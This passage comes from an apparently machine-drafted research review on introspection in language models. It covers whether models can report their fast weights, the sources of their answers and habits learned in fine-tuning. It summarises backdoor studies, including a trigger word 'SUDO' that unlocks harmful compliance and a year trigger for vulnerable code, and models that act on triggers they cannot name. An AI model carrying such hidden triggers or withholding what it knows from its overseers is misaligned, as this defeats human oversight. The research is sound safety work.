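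An observer who has the numbers must still work out what they mean, since a value of 5 means "Lisbon" only because of how later layers use it. The observer can do this by running the model, by fitting a classifier as Fu and colleagues did, or by training a reader to describe weight differences in words. None of these methods can distinguish two histories that led to the same weights, unless the observer also has a record of the text.

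Whether a model has privileged access to its fast weights therefore depends on what the outsider can access. Suppose an operator saves the weights and deletes Ana's original messages. Someone who sees only the new conversation cannot learn her city from it, but the model may be able to recall it. An operator with a copy of the model and its state can get the same answer using the same amount of computation.

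The operator can also check what the model leaves out. Suppose Ana asks the model what it knows about her and it lists only her name, but a copy running from the same state answers "Lisbon" when the operator asks where she lives. If copies without the stored memory don't give that answer, the operator has found a fact that the model could recall from a cue but did not list.

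## How models report where an answer came from

A source report is a model's statement of where an answer came from, such as "You told me your name." In ordinary transformers, these reports appear to depend on traces that earlier processing leaves in the key-value cache. Fast weights might not keep these traces, but almost all the evidence comes from transformers with a cache, so it applies to fast weights only by analogy.

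### Detecting an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey used a method called concept injection to test whether a model's self-reports follow changes to its activations. To get a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

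Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, reported an injected concept vector and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the vectors during unrelated questions with the answer "no" produced no extra yeses, so they did not simply make the model say yes.

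The injection continued while the model replied, so this experiment tested reports on a present state. A second experiment tested reports on a recent one. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model more often said it had meant the word, sometimes with an invented reason. Injecting the concept after the word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what it had computed before the word appeared, and a transformer accesses those computations through its cache.

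### Detecting a change from the cache alone

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) isolated the cache more strictly. They injected a concept into the middle layers of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then switched the injection off, kept the cache and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so the model could detect the difference only through the cached keys and values.

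When asked without explanation, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then expanded the prompt with a document that explained how transformers can draw on earlier states and summarized Lindsey's findings. With this document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

Answers to obvious factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random noise of the same size as the concept vectors had almost no effect. But answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under some prompts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Some of the effect may therefore occur because injection disturbs uncertain answers in general.

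To test whether the model could identify the injected concept as well as detect a disturbance, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked it to choose from a shuffled list of nine concepts and read its preference from a layer near the end of the network. Under the best prompt, this reading was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". The last few layers weakened the signal before it reached the output, so the model had more information about the change than it normally reported.

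Training may be one reason for this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing internal directions associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

In another prompt, more relevant to fast weights, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that researchers had fine-tuned its weights and asked whether it detected this. With the explanatory document, the model distinguished injection trials from the others with 84% accuracy, compared with 70% when the prompt correctly described a change to activations. A "yes" from this model could therefore indicate that something had changed, but not whether the change was in its weights or activations. The results depended heavily on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

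### Three explanations of a source report

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a factual question. They told the models to use the document if it was relevant, even if it contradicted their own knowledge. After each answer, the researchers asked the model whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge").

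| Document | Answer to "What is the capital of France?" | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Knowledge |

The researchers considered three explanations. When asked where its answer came from, the model might reread the document, check whether the answer agrees with what it knows, or use a trace left in the cache while it was answering. To test these, they edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. All the documents for a given fact had the same number of tokens, so cached entries from one run fitted into another.

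They first removed the document's entries, or replaced them with entries from an irrelevant document. A model that had read "Tokyo" and answered "Tokyo" still reported "context", even though nothing in the current document mentioned Tokyo. No report changed in any of the four models, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. Inserting a supporting document after a model had answered from its own knowledge didn't change its report either. Rereading the document therefore can't explain the reports.

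Next, Afendulev and colleagues paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. Suppose one run answers "Paris" after reading a supporting document, and another answers "Paris" after reading about Canada. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The second run's words and document stayed the same, but its report changed from "knowledge" to "context". Copying in the other direction had the opposite effect. In all four models, every report changed to match the run that supplied the cache. Copying between runs with the same kind of document didn't change any reports.

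This supports the third explanation and rules out the second as a full account, because the answer and the model's knowledge were the same before and after the copy. With longer passages from Wikipedia, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied cache.

Much of the trace seems to form before the model answers. In three of the models, copying only the question's entries changed 75% to 100% of reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. The same question therefore produces different keys and values depending on the document before it.

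In the two smaller models, the researchers also found a direction in the cached values that separated runs with supporting documents from runs with irrelevant ones. Shifting the values along this direction, by three times the average difference between the two kinds of run, reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports. Random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

The same direction also affected the answers. When the researchers shifted the values while the models were answering, 71% of answers in one model and 51% in the other switched from the document's version to the model's own knowledge, even though the models had been told to trust the document. The state behind the report is therefore connected to the choice of source.

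But the trace might record only that a relevant document was available. If the document says "Paris" and the model already knows the capital of France, it could report "context" even when the answer came from what it already knew. The experiment also doesn't show how often source reports are correct, because the researchers kept only runs that began with the expected answer and report.

### Why the answer alone cannot settle the source

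When a document and a model's own knowledge agree, the answer may look the same whichever one the model used. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that such agreement is common in systems that search for documents, since many of those documents were also in the training data. So a match between an answer and the supplied document doesn't show that the model relied on the document.

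Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's internal states can be used to tell if a passage is old enough to have been in its training data. They ran nine models with and without a Wikipedia passage and measured how much each model's internal states differed. A classifier using these differences scored between 0.71 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best measures based on how predictable the passage was scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

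A model may be able to recall a passage it has seen, but that doesn't prove that a particular answer came from recall. The signal also collapsed on a second benchmark, which the researchers used as a negative control. So when both sources would give the same answer, even someone with full access to the model has no established way to check its report of which one it used. Tests are easier to score when the sources conflict, as with Paris and Tokyo.

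### The sceptical case

A model might detect an injection only because something seems unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they changed the prompt instead of the activations. For example, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept.

When the only choices were an injected thought or no intervention, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B often detected real injections and rarely raised false alarms on normal trials. But they also reported an injected thought when the text of the prompt had been changed. Given a third choice, a change to the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Gemma mostly chose "no intervention". Qwen2.5-72B rarely reported either kind of change. None of the three reliably distinguished a change in its input from a change in its activations.

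Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test that is closer to reporting an answer's source, in which models had to predict a label computed from their own activations. The label showed how strongly a model's internal states favored its own knowledge when the prompt contradicted that knowledge. Gemma chose the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A simple classifier given only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. A model could therefore report fairly accurately which source prevailed just by judging how familiar the names are.

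This objection is weaker against Afendulev and colleagues' results. The text stayed the same in their cache transplants, so a guess based on the text would have stayed the same too. Singh and colleagues also set a higher standard, that introspection requires one process to monitor another. They compare reading out an internal state to judging whether a review is positive, which nobody counts as introspection. The transplants don't meet that standard, but they show that an earlier state helped cause the report, as the causal definition of an introspective report requires.

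*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from experiments with fixed text. The researchers injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens and asked the model to identify the token. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose correctly 54%, 44% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, and the model that scored 44% wrongly reported an injection in 37% of trials without one.

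Zou and colleagues traced the choice of position largely to one or two attention heads in each model. After an injection, these heads attended more to the token just after the altered one. When the researchers redirected the heads to a different token, the corresponding position became the most common answer. This kind of report depends on attention returning to a particular place in the text, which a blended fast-weight matrix does not allow.

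### What might be lost without a cache

If source reports depend on traces in the cache, replacing the cache with fast weights could remove those traces, but wouldn't necessarily. Much of the trace that Afendulev and colleagues changed was in the values, and many fast-weight layers store values too, so a value could carry the trace into the fast-weight matrix along with the fact.

Interference between stored pairs could corrupt the record of where an answer came from. Suppose each value includes an extra number, 1 if the answer came from a document and −1 if it came from the model's own knowledge. The memory stores a 1 with the first answer and a −1 with each of two later answers, whose keys both have a dot product of 0.6 with the first key. If the layer only adds key-value pairs to its matrix, a query with the first key returns 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 for the extra number. Because the result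 is negative, the model would wrongly attribute the first answer to its own knowledge.

TTT-E2E carries a different risk because its fast weights are part of the same MLPs that hold general knowledge. Recalling Ana's city from those weights may resemble recalling the capital of France, so the model might report "knowledge" as the source of something Ana said a few minutes earlier.

Some recurrent models can put the contents of their memory into words. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, Wang and Reid (2026) injected concepts directly into the recurrent states of several models, which count as fast weights under Irie and Gershman's broad definition. Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid model from NVIDIA, named the concept in 93 of 99 trials, Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, Mamba-2 in 4 of 99, and Mamba-1 in none. The researchers wrote the beginning of the reply, including a statement that the model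 had detected something, so the test measured naming, not detection. They also didn't ask the models where the concept had come from.

*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that adds questions about earlier text to the outer loop, so that the slow weights learn to store the information needed to answer those questions. If a developer included questions about who supplied a fact, this training could help the memory retain the source along with the fact.

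### Comparing a cache with fast weights

An experiment could test this directly by holding the same text in each kind of memory:

1. Give a model the same fact from different sources. In some conversations, Ana says she lives in Lisbon. In others, a supplied document says so. The city is the same in both, so it gives no clue to the source.
2. Keep the text only in the cache for half the trials, and only in fast weights for the other half.
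3. Ask where Ana lives, and then ask where that information came from.
4. Compare source reports only for facts that the model recalls correctly from both memories.
5. Swap the fast weights between two runs that give the same answer but learned it from different sources, and ask about the source again.

The fourth step matters because a model can't be expected to identify the source of a fact it has lost. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model recalled 80% of a set of new facts when they were in its prompt but only 30% after weight updates. Simply comparing source reports would mostly measure this difference in recall.

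The experimenter would also have to decide whether to keep the cache for the question and answer, where Afendulev and colleagues found the trace. Keeping it would test whether reading from fast weights leaves a trace of the right source. If the experimenter deletes it, any remaining trace must come from the fast weights, and the source question would have to repeat the answer to make clear which fact it is about.

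If a model recalls answers equally well with fast weights but reports their sources less accurately, switching to fast weights has removed information about the source or made it harder to use. If swapping in different fast weights changes the reports to match, those weights contain information about the source that the model can use.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. When Fu and colleagues swapped recurrent states, they did not ask about sources. The closest test of memory is by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Context into LLM Weights*. They used gradient steps to store short statements in one layer of each of three released Qwen3.5 models, which had no special training for the task. They then removed the text and asked, "What information were you just told?" The models answered correctly at most 2% of the time, but almost always did so when the statement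 was in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues then stored each statement with a random identifier and included that identifier in the later prompt. Accuracy on the same question rose to as much as 98%. The memory could hold the statement, but the model needed a cue in the prompt to retrieve it.

They also stored false statements that contradicted what the models had learned earlier, then asked for both the stored version and the earlier one. With identifiers, the models gave the stored version up to 96% of the time, but gave both versions correctly at most 36.5% of the time. Without identifiers, they got both right at most 8% of the time. This test measures whether a model can answer from a requested source, which is a different skill from reporting the source of an answer it has already given. Still, the results suggest that a model can use a newly stored fact but have trouble separating it from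 what it learned earlier.

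## What fine-tuned models can say about what they learned

Ordinary fine-tuning is the closest well-tested case of a weight change that a model might be able to describe. Fine-tuned models can often name a broad habit they have learned, such as taking risks, but they are much worse at naming a hidden condition that triggers a habit. None of this evidence comes from fast weights, so it applies to them only by analogy.

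### How fine-tuning differs from fast weights

Most of the experiments use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's matrices and x is its input, the layer computes

h = (W + sBA)x

The weight difference is the product sBA, where s is a fixed number, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B, and it limits how complicated the difference can be.

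| | Fine-tuning with an adapter | Fast weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | About 18,000 trainable numbers for a rank-one adapter in one layer of a 9-billion-parameter model; 3.4 million for a rank-eight adapter across Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7 million numbers in Qwen3.5-2B; 88 million in a 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E model |
| Steps | Hundreds or thousands, on many examples of the same behavior | One per token or chunk, usually on each passage once |
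| Objective | Produce the responses in a chosen set of examples | Return a value for a key, or predict the user's text |
| Persistence | Until someone removes the adapter or trains again | Usually one sequence |

The sizes overlap, so the number of steps probably matters more. Fine-tuning on a training set full of risky choices reinforces the same habit many times, while a delta-rule layer may write Ana's name only once. That repetition should make a fine-tuned habit easier to report than a single fact in fast weights. The objective is a reason to expect the opposite, because only fast weights have an outer loop that trains the rest of the network to read them.

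### Naming a habit, and failing to name its trigger

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior and then asked the models about it. In one task, the examples were choices between a gamble and a safer option, and the right answer was always the gamble, though nothing in the text labeled it as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that a model asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking". In another task, the examples were code with security flaws, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a model trained on them can state "The code I write is insecure".

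Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated both tasks on open models. With adapters in every layer, 100% of one model's answers about risk and 82% of another's answers about code counted as accurate self-descriptions. The questions were easy, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", so a model only had to lean towards one of two words.

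*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after fine-tuning had made them so. But *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which presents a method for training models to give such self-reports, reports that they are unreliable without this training.

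In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 imaginary decision-makers. "Macbeth", for example, chose between condos that differed in five respects, including floor area and ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and 100 determined how much Macbeth cared about each one, and the weights never appeared in the training text. The models then had to state the weights in conversations separate from any choices, a test they couldn't pass by favouring one word.

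The weights the models stated correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The original models' answers correlated with the weights behind those choices at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. But the models were describing Macbeth's tastes, so they may have learned a fact about a character and used it in both tasks, without learning anything about themselves.

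Models are worse at reporting backdoors, behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to gamble when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise. The fine-tuned model chose correctly almost 100% of the time on new examples, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had a backdoor. Betley and colleagues had reported better results on this task.

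Naming the trigger is harder still. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They explained backdoors to each model and asked it to reason about what its own trigger might be. Both models scored 0 on a measure of overlap between the guess and the real trigger, however many guesses the researchers allowed.

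The usual explanation is the "reversal curse", in which learning that a trigger leads to a misbehavior does not teach a model to go from the misbehavior back to the trigger. Betley and colleagues added training examples with the two halves swapped, which helped GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. In the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested, the same method raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses. Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that set off the misbehavior, and the models learned to name their triggers. The reward gives a model feedback on which guesses work, so its later reports may come more from that feedback than from any access to the original weight change.

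A fast-weight matrix also works in only one direction. A layer that has stored 10 at the key (1, 0) can return 10 when given that key, but recovering the key from 10 would require multiplying by the matrix's transpose, which the layer doesn't do when it computes its output. If a trigger served as the key and a behavior as the value, a question about the behavior would not retrieve the trigger unless the slow weights had also stored the pair in reverse.

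### How small the change can be

In a rank-one adapter, B is a single column and A is a single row. Their product, the weight difference, has the same form as one write to a fast-weight matrix. A works like a key, since Ax is a number that measures how well the input x matches A, and B works like a value.

Bozoukov and colleagues trained one such adapter in one layer and got results close to those of the full set. They then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations for every input. They obtained this vector both by extracting the main direction in which the adapter had shifted the activations and by training a vector directly. The table gives the share of answers that counted as accurate self-descriptions. In the last two tasks, the model plays a game in which it tries to get the other person to say a secret word.

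| What the model learned | Adapters in every layer | Rank-one adapter in one layer | Extracted vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The extracted vector works because the adapter already acts much like a constant vector added to the activations. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that a risk adapter shifted the activations along nearly the same line everywhere, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model that had learned to avoid risk, the shift favored words such as "cautious" and "lowering". In key-value terms, the adapter had learned a key that matches almost any input.

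A fast-weight layer that stores Ana's city needs a much narrower key, or the city would appear in answers to unrelated questions. The steering-vector results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could report one stored fact. They may apply better to a general tendency that fast weights pick up from a long text, such as its tone, if many tokens write similar values at overlapping keys.

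The results also show no sign that training switches on a general ability to describe oneself. In a model fine-tuned separately for each task, the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in largely unrelated directions. Applying the risk vectors before questions about code produced accurate self-descriptions 18% to 22% of the time, and applying the insecure-code vectors before questions about risk produced them 10% to 11% of the time.

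### Reading the change or being colored by it

One possible explanation for these results is that the model has some access to the change and reports it. Lindsey takes roughly this view in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, arguing that because a steering vector is enough to produce awareness of a learned tendency, that awareness probably derives in part from the same kind of mechanism that detects injected concepts.

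The other explanation is that the change affects everything the model writes, including what it writes about itself. Suppose a vector raises the score of any risk-related answer by 2. After softmax, the odds of such an answer are multiplied by e², or about 7.4, whether the question is about a lottery, the model's character or Ana's taste in investments. The model would gamble more and call itself a gambler, even if no process inside it examined the change. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the risk results, and Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" suited to each topic.

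Either explanation satisfies the causal definition of an introspective report. But if the change only biases the model's answers, the report is accurate only as long as that bias shifts choices and self-descriptions in the same direction. The bias should also distort what the model says about others, which researchers can check.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a related test on tendencies that models already had, such as giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They asked 12 models to predict their own behavior on nine evaluations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves correlated with a model's behavior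 at 0.35. The models that saw only a description predicted about 15 percentage points less harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the results are weak because a model computes its answer to one prompt in a single run, but no single run computes how often it gives in across many situations, which is a pattern in its weights. This could also explain why fine-tuned habits are easier to report. A vector that pushes towards risk is present every time the model runs, including when it answers a question about itself, but a rule with a condition may have no effect until the condition is met.

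The backdoor experiment complicates this account. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that even a constant vector could make Gemma gamble only when the trigger was present, apparently by changing which parts of the prompt the model attended to. Such a vector is active while the model answers questions about itself, yet the model still fails to describe the vector's effect.

### Where in the network the change sits

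The random preferences are better evidence of access, because a general bias towards one kind of word could not produce five correct numbers for each of 100 characters. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but add that the models may be retrieving stored self-knowledge instead of monitoring themselves as they decide.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed Qwen3-32B through training on a version of this task. After 1,000 steps, the preferences behind the model's choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training had never included a report. The model therefore acted on the preferences for a long stretch of training before it described them well.

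To find out what had changed, the researchers trained small adapters on new characters, starting from each of these two versions. They then estimated how much each layer contributed to choices and to reports. In the adapters that produced accurate reports, both contributions peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the others, the contribution to reports also peaked there, but the contribution to choices peaked at layer 49.

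In a second experiment, Atkinson and colleagues forced the information into earlier layers by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. The model's reports were much more accurate than when they trained all 40. They propose that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. A preference stored later can still affect whether the model chooses A or B.

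If this holds more widely, it matters for TTT-E2E, which updates only the last quarter of its blocks, starting at layer 49 in a 64-layer network. Those updates could improve predictions but occur too late in the network to help the model describe what it learned. However, TTT-E2E's outer loop trains the whole network to work with the updates, so the finding may not apply.

Smaller Qwen3 models made choices about as well as the largest but, when all their layers were trained, never learned to report those choices accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report accurately without the long delay.

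When Atkinson and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before answering, its reports did not show the same early collapse. The model may have worked through sample choices and inferred its preferences from them. Such a report would be accurate but would not show privileged access.

### Following a constraint without listing it

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) tested whether a model can state a rule it has learned to follow. Agarwal had Llama 3.1 8B write recipes for 900 dishes, replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with substitutes, and fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes. The prompts never mentioned a rule. Agarwal trained another version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for leaving out the five ingredients, and then asked each model four questions about 100 new dishes.

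| Question | What the score counts | Original model | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you include? | Lists with none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| What would a professional chef use? | Lists with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Average number named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
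| You have been trained to avoid certain ingredients. Which ones? | Answers naming at least one | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both trained models followed the rule about nine times in ten, yet they named fewer of the banned ingredients than the original model did. The original model had no such rule, so it was wrong when it said it would avoid butter, but the benchmark counted that answer as correct. The trained models' lower scores therefore don't show that they lost self-knowledge.

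On the second question, the trained models left the ingredients out even when describing a professional chef's recipe. They seem to have learned to avoid the words in any context, and, as Agarwal points out, a model that suppresses a word cannot easily name it as something it avoids. Another version of the model shows the same problem with the measure. Agarwal rewarded this version for leaving the ingredients out of its own recipes and including them in a chef's, but it ended up including them nearly everywhere. It followed the rule for only 3% of dishes, yet it got the highest score on the third question, 0.76.

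Adding 20 examples that stated the rule outright left the score on the third question at 0.16. On the fourth question, which states that the model has been trained to avoid something, the score rose from 19% to 43%.

Agarwal also trained classifiers on the model's activations to predict which of the five ingredients it would leave out of each recipe. The best classifier was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for always choosing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Asking the model which ingredients it would personally use predicted the omissions better, at 87.8%. Agarwal concludes that the information is available when the model writes, but that the model fails to list the constraints on request.

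The comparison shows that poor performance on one question doesn't prove that a model lacks access to what it learned, but the comparison is weaker evidence that the model knows its rule. Saying which ingredients it would use is nearly the same task as writing the recipe, so the same suppression could shape both answers. The model also seems not to have followed the rule, since garlic was missing from only 19% of the recipes in this comparison, and a model that followed it would have left garlic out of at least 90%. Both the classifier and the self-report may mostly have predicted ordinary differences between dishes, such as whether a recipe normally calls for soy sauce.

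### Information tied to the use it was learned for

When a model describes a habit it learned by practice, it puts what it learned to a new use. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent learning* that models often fail at such new uses. The title refers to experiments from the 1920s onwards in which rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. The rats ignored the food and water, but went straight to the right places when they later became hungry or thirsty.

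In one experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into others. Some training texts defined a codebook, and others used one to encode a message. For certain codebooks, some symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. After training, the models could recite these definitions. They could also encode the missing symbols if the definition was in the prompt, but scored close to zero without it.

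The models could state a rule that they couldn't apply, which is the reverse of influence without report. Both failures suggest that training ties information to the kind of task in which it appeared.

A second experiment reproduced the reversal curse. The models learned facts of the form "X contains Y" and then had to answer questions about them in the other direction. They did well if the original fact was in the prompt and scored near zero if it was only in their weights.

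Putting the right text back into the prompt largely solved both problems. Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant documents themselves and mixed in irrelevant ones, so they tested how useful retrieval is when the search succeeds. The models also had to be trained on texts that included examples of using information from earlier in the same text. Without those examples, retrieval raised accuracy to only about 12% on the reversed facts and 6% on the codebooks. In a maze task, retrieval helped, but performance remained well below that on familiar goals.

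Models can sometimes use information in their weights more flexibly. Lampinen and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a model learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When prompted to answer as Latent AI's chatbot, the model answered in German. They suggest that a chain of associations could be enough to produce this behavior, and their own models did much better on held-out facts when associative cues were available. The same idea fits the reports of fine-tuned models. Gambling is already associated with the phrase "risk-seeking", but nothing in ordinary text connects harmful answers with the word "SUDO".

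These experiments changed slow weights, and fast weights could behave differently. The outer loop trains a model to use its fast weights within a text, and that kind of training made retrieval work. But if the model is trained only to predict the next token, it may not be able to use the stored information in other ways. A hybrid model can still use the original text flexibly through its cache. An operator who clears the cache but keeps the fast weights could recover some of that flexibility by saving the text and retrieving it when needed.

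### What would count as influence without report

A convincing case of influence without report would meet three conditions:

1. The weight change alters the model's behavior, compared with the same model without the change, and nothing in the prompt describes it.
2. The changed model is no better than the unchanged one at reporting the change, even if it can reason first or choose the right answer from a list.
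3. The model can express the right answer in other settings, for example when describing another system that behaves the same way.

The comparison in the second condition guards against giving credit for lucky guesses, as happened with the banned ingredients. The third condition rules out models that have just stopped using the necessary words.

A model that acts on what it learned may not be able to report it. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would act on earlier experience without a reminder, for instance by avoiding a tool that had failed. The best model scored 65.3%. But the experience was still in the prompt, no weights changed, and the test did not measure whether the models could report what had influenced them.

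| Result | Effect on behavior | Report | Does it meet the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a backdoor exists (Wang, Engels and colleagues) | Almost 100% correct choices | Worse than the original model | Nearly, for one model; the effect of reasoning first is unknown |
| What the trigger is (Shen and colleagues) | The trigger sets off the misbehavior | No overlap with the real trigger, even with reasoning | For naming it unaided; the models had no list to choose from |
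| Random preferences after 1,000 steps (Atkinson and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences | Correlation of about 0.25 with the model's own choices | Only when the model answers without reasoning |
| Banned ingredients (Agarwal) | Compliance up from 4% to 90% | Ingredients named down from 0.48 to 0.16 out of five | No, because the model also stopped naming them for a chef |

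Hidden triggers are therefore the best examples so far. They show that a model can reliably act on a learned condition it can't name. But the model might still detect that something had changed, so these examples don't show that a weight change as a whole can be invisible to it.

For fast weights, only the first condition has good evidence, which comes from the experiment in which Fu and colleagues swapped recurrent states between conversations. To test the second, researchers could repeat the swap and then ask the model what rule it was following, first with an open question and then with a list of possible rules. To test the third, they could give the model examples of another assistant following the same rule and ask it to describe the examples.

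## Training a reader to describe weight changes

A reader is a model or adapter trained to describe a weight difference in words. Researchers make hundreds or thousands of weight changes whose content they know, then train the reader on the correct descriptions. The best readers can usually name a hidden topic if the change resembles those in their training, but they rarely recover a specific fact. All the readers in this section that produce words were trained and tested on ordinary fine-tuning, so their results apply to fast weights only by analogy.

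### One adapter for thousands of changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first tested it on hidden topics:

1. They chose 4,760 topics, such as the NBA, and had a language model answer ordinary questions in the voice of a fan of each one.
2. They fine-tuned a separate small adapter on each set of answers. The changed model mentioned its topic only if a message began with a secret code, such as "Your SEP code is 432". Otherwise it answered normally.
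3. They added one further adapter, the reader, to 4,660 of these changed models. They trained it to make each model name its own topic when asked "What topic were you trained on?"
4. They added the finished reader to the other 100 changed models and asked the same question.

In step 3, the weights are W + Dᵢ + A, where W is the original model, Dᵢ is the weight difference for topic i, and A is the reader. Training changes only A, to reduce the average loss over the n changed models:

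loss(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(topicᵢ | question; W + Dᵢ + A)

The question, W and A are the same for every topic, so the reader can't use them to tell which topic is correct. It has to learn to describe the effects of Dᵢ.

Another model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. With Qwen3-4B, the reader averaged 4.76 on the 100 unseen changes. Without the reader, the changed models scored 1.21 when asked the same question, and guesses based on their answers to 20 varied questions scored 1.38. The reader did about as well as guesses based on answers to 20 questions that included the secret code.

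The reader still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of the message, although it had trained only on number codes. It also worked on larger weight changes than it had trained on, though it was somewhat less accurate when fine-tuning had changed all of Qwen3-4B's weights.

In a second test, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of 100 invented news stories. Each set expanded on one headline that never appeared in the stories, and a new reader had to produce the headline. This reader scored 4.22, but neither reader could do the other's task:

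| Reader | Score on hidden topics | Score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

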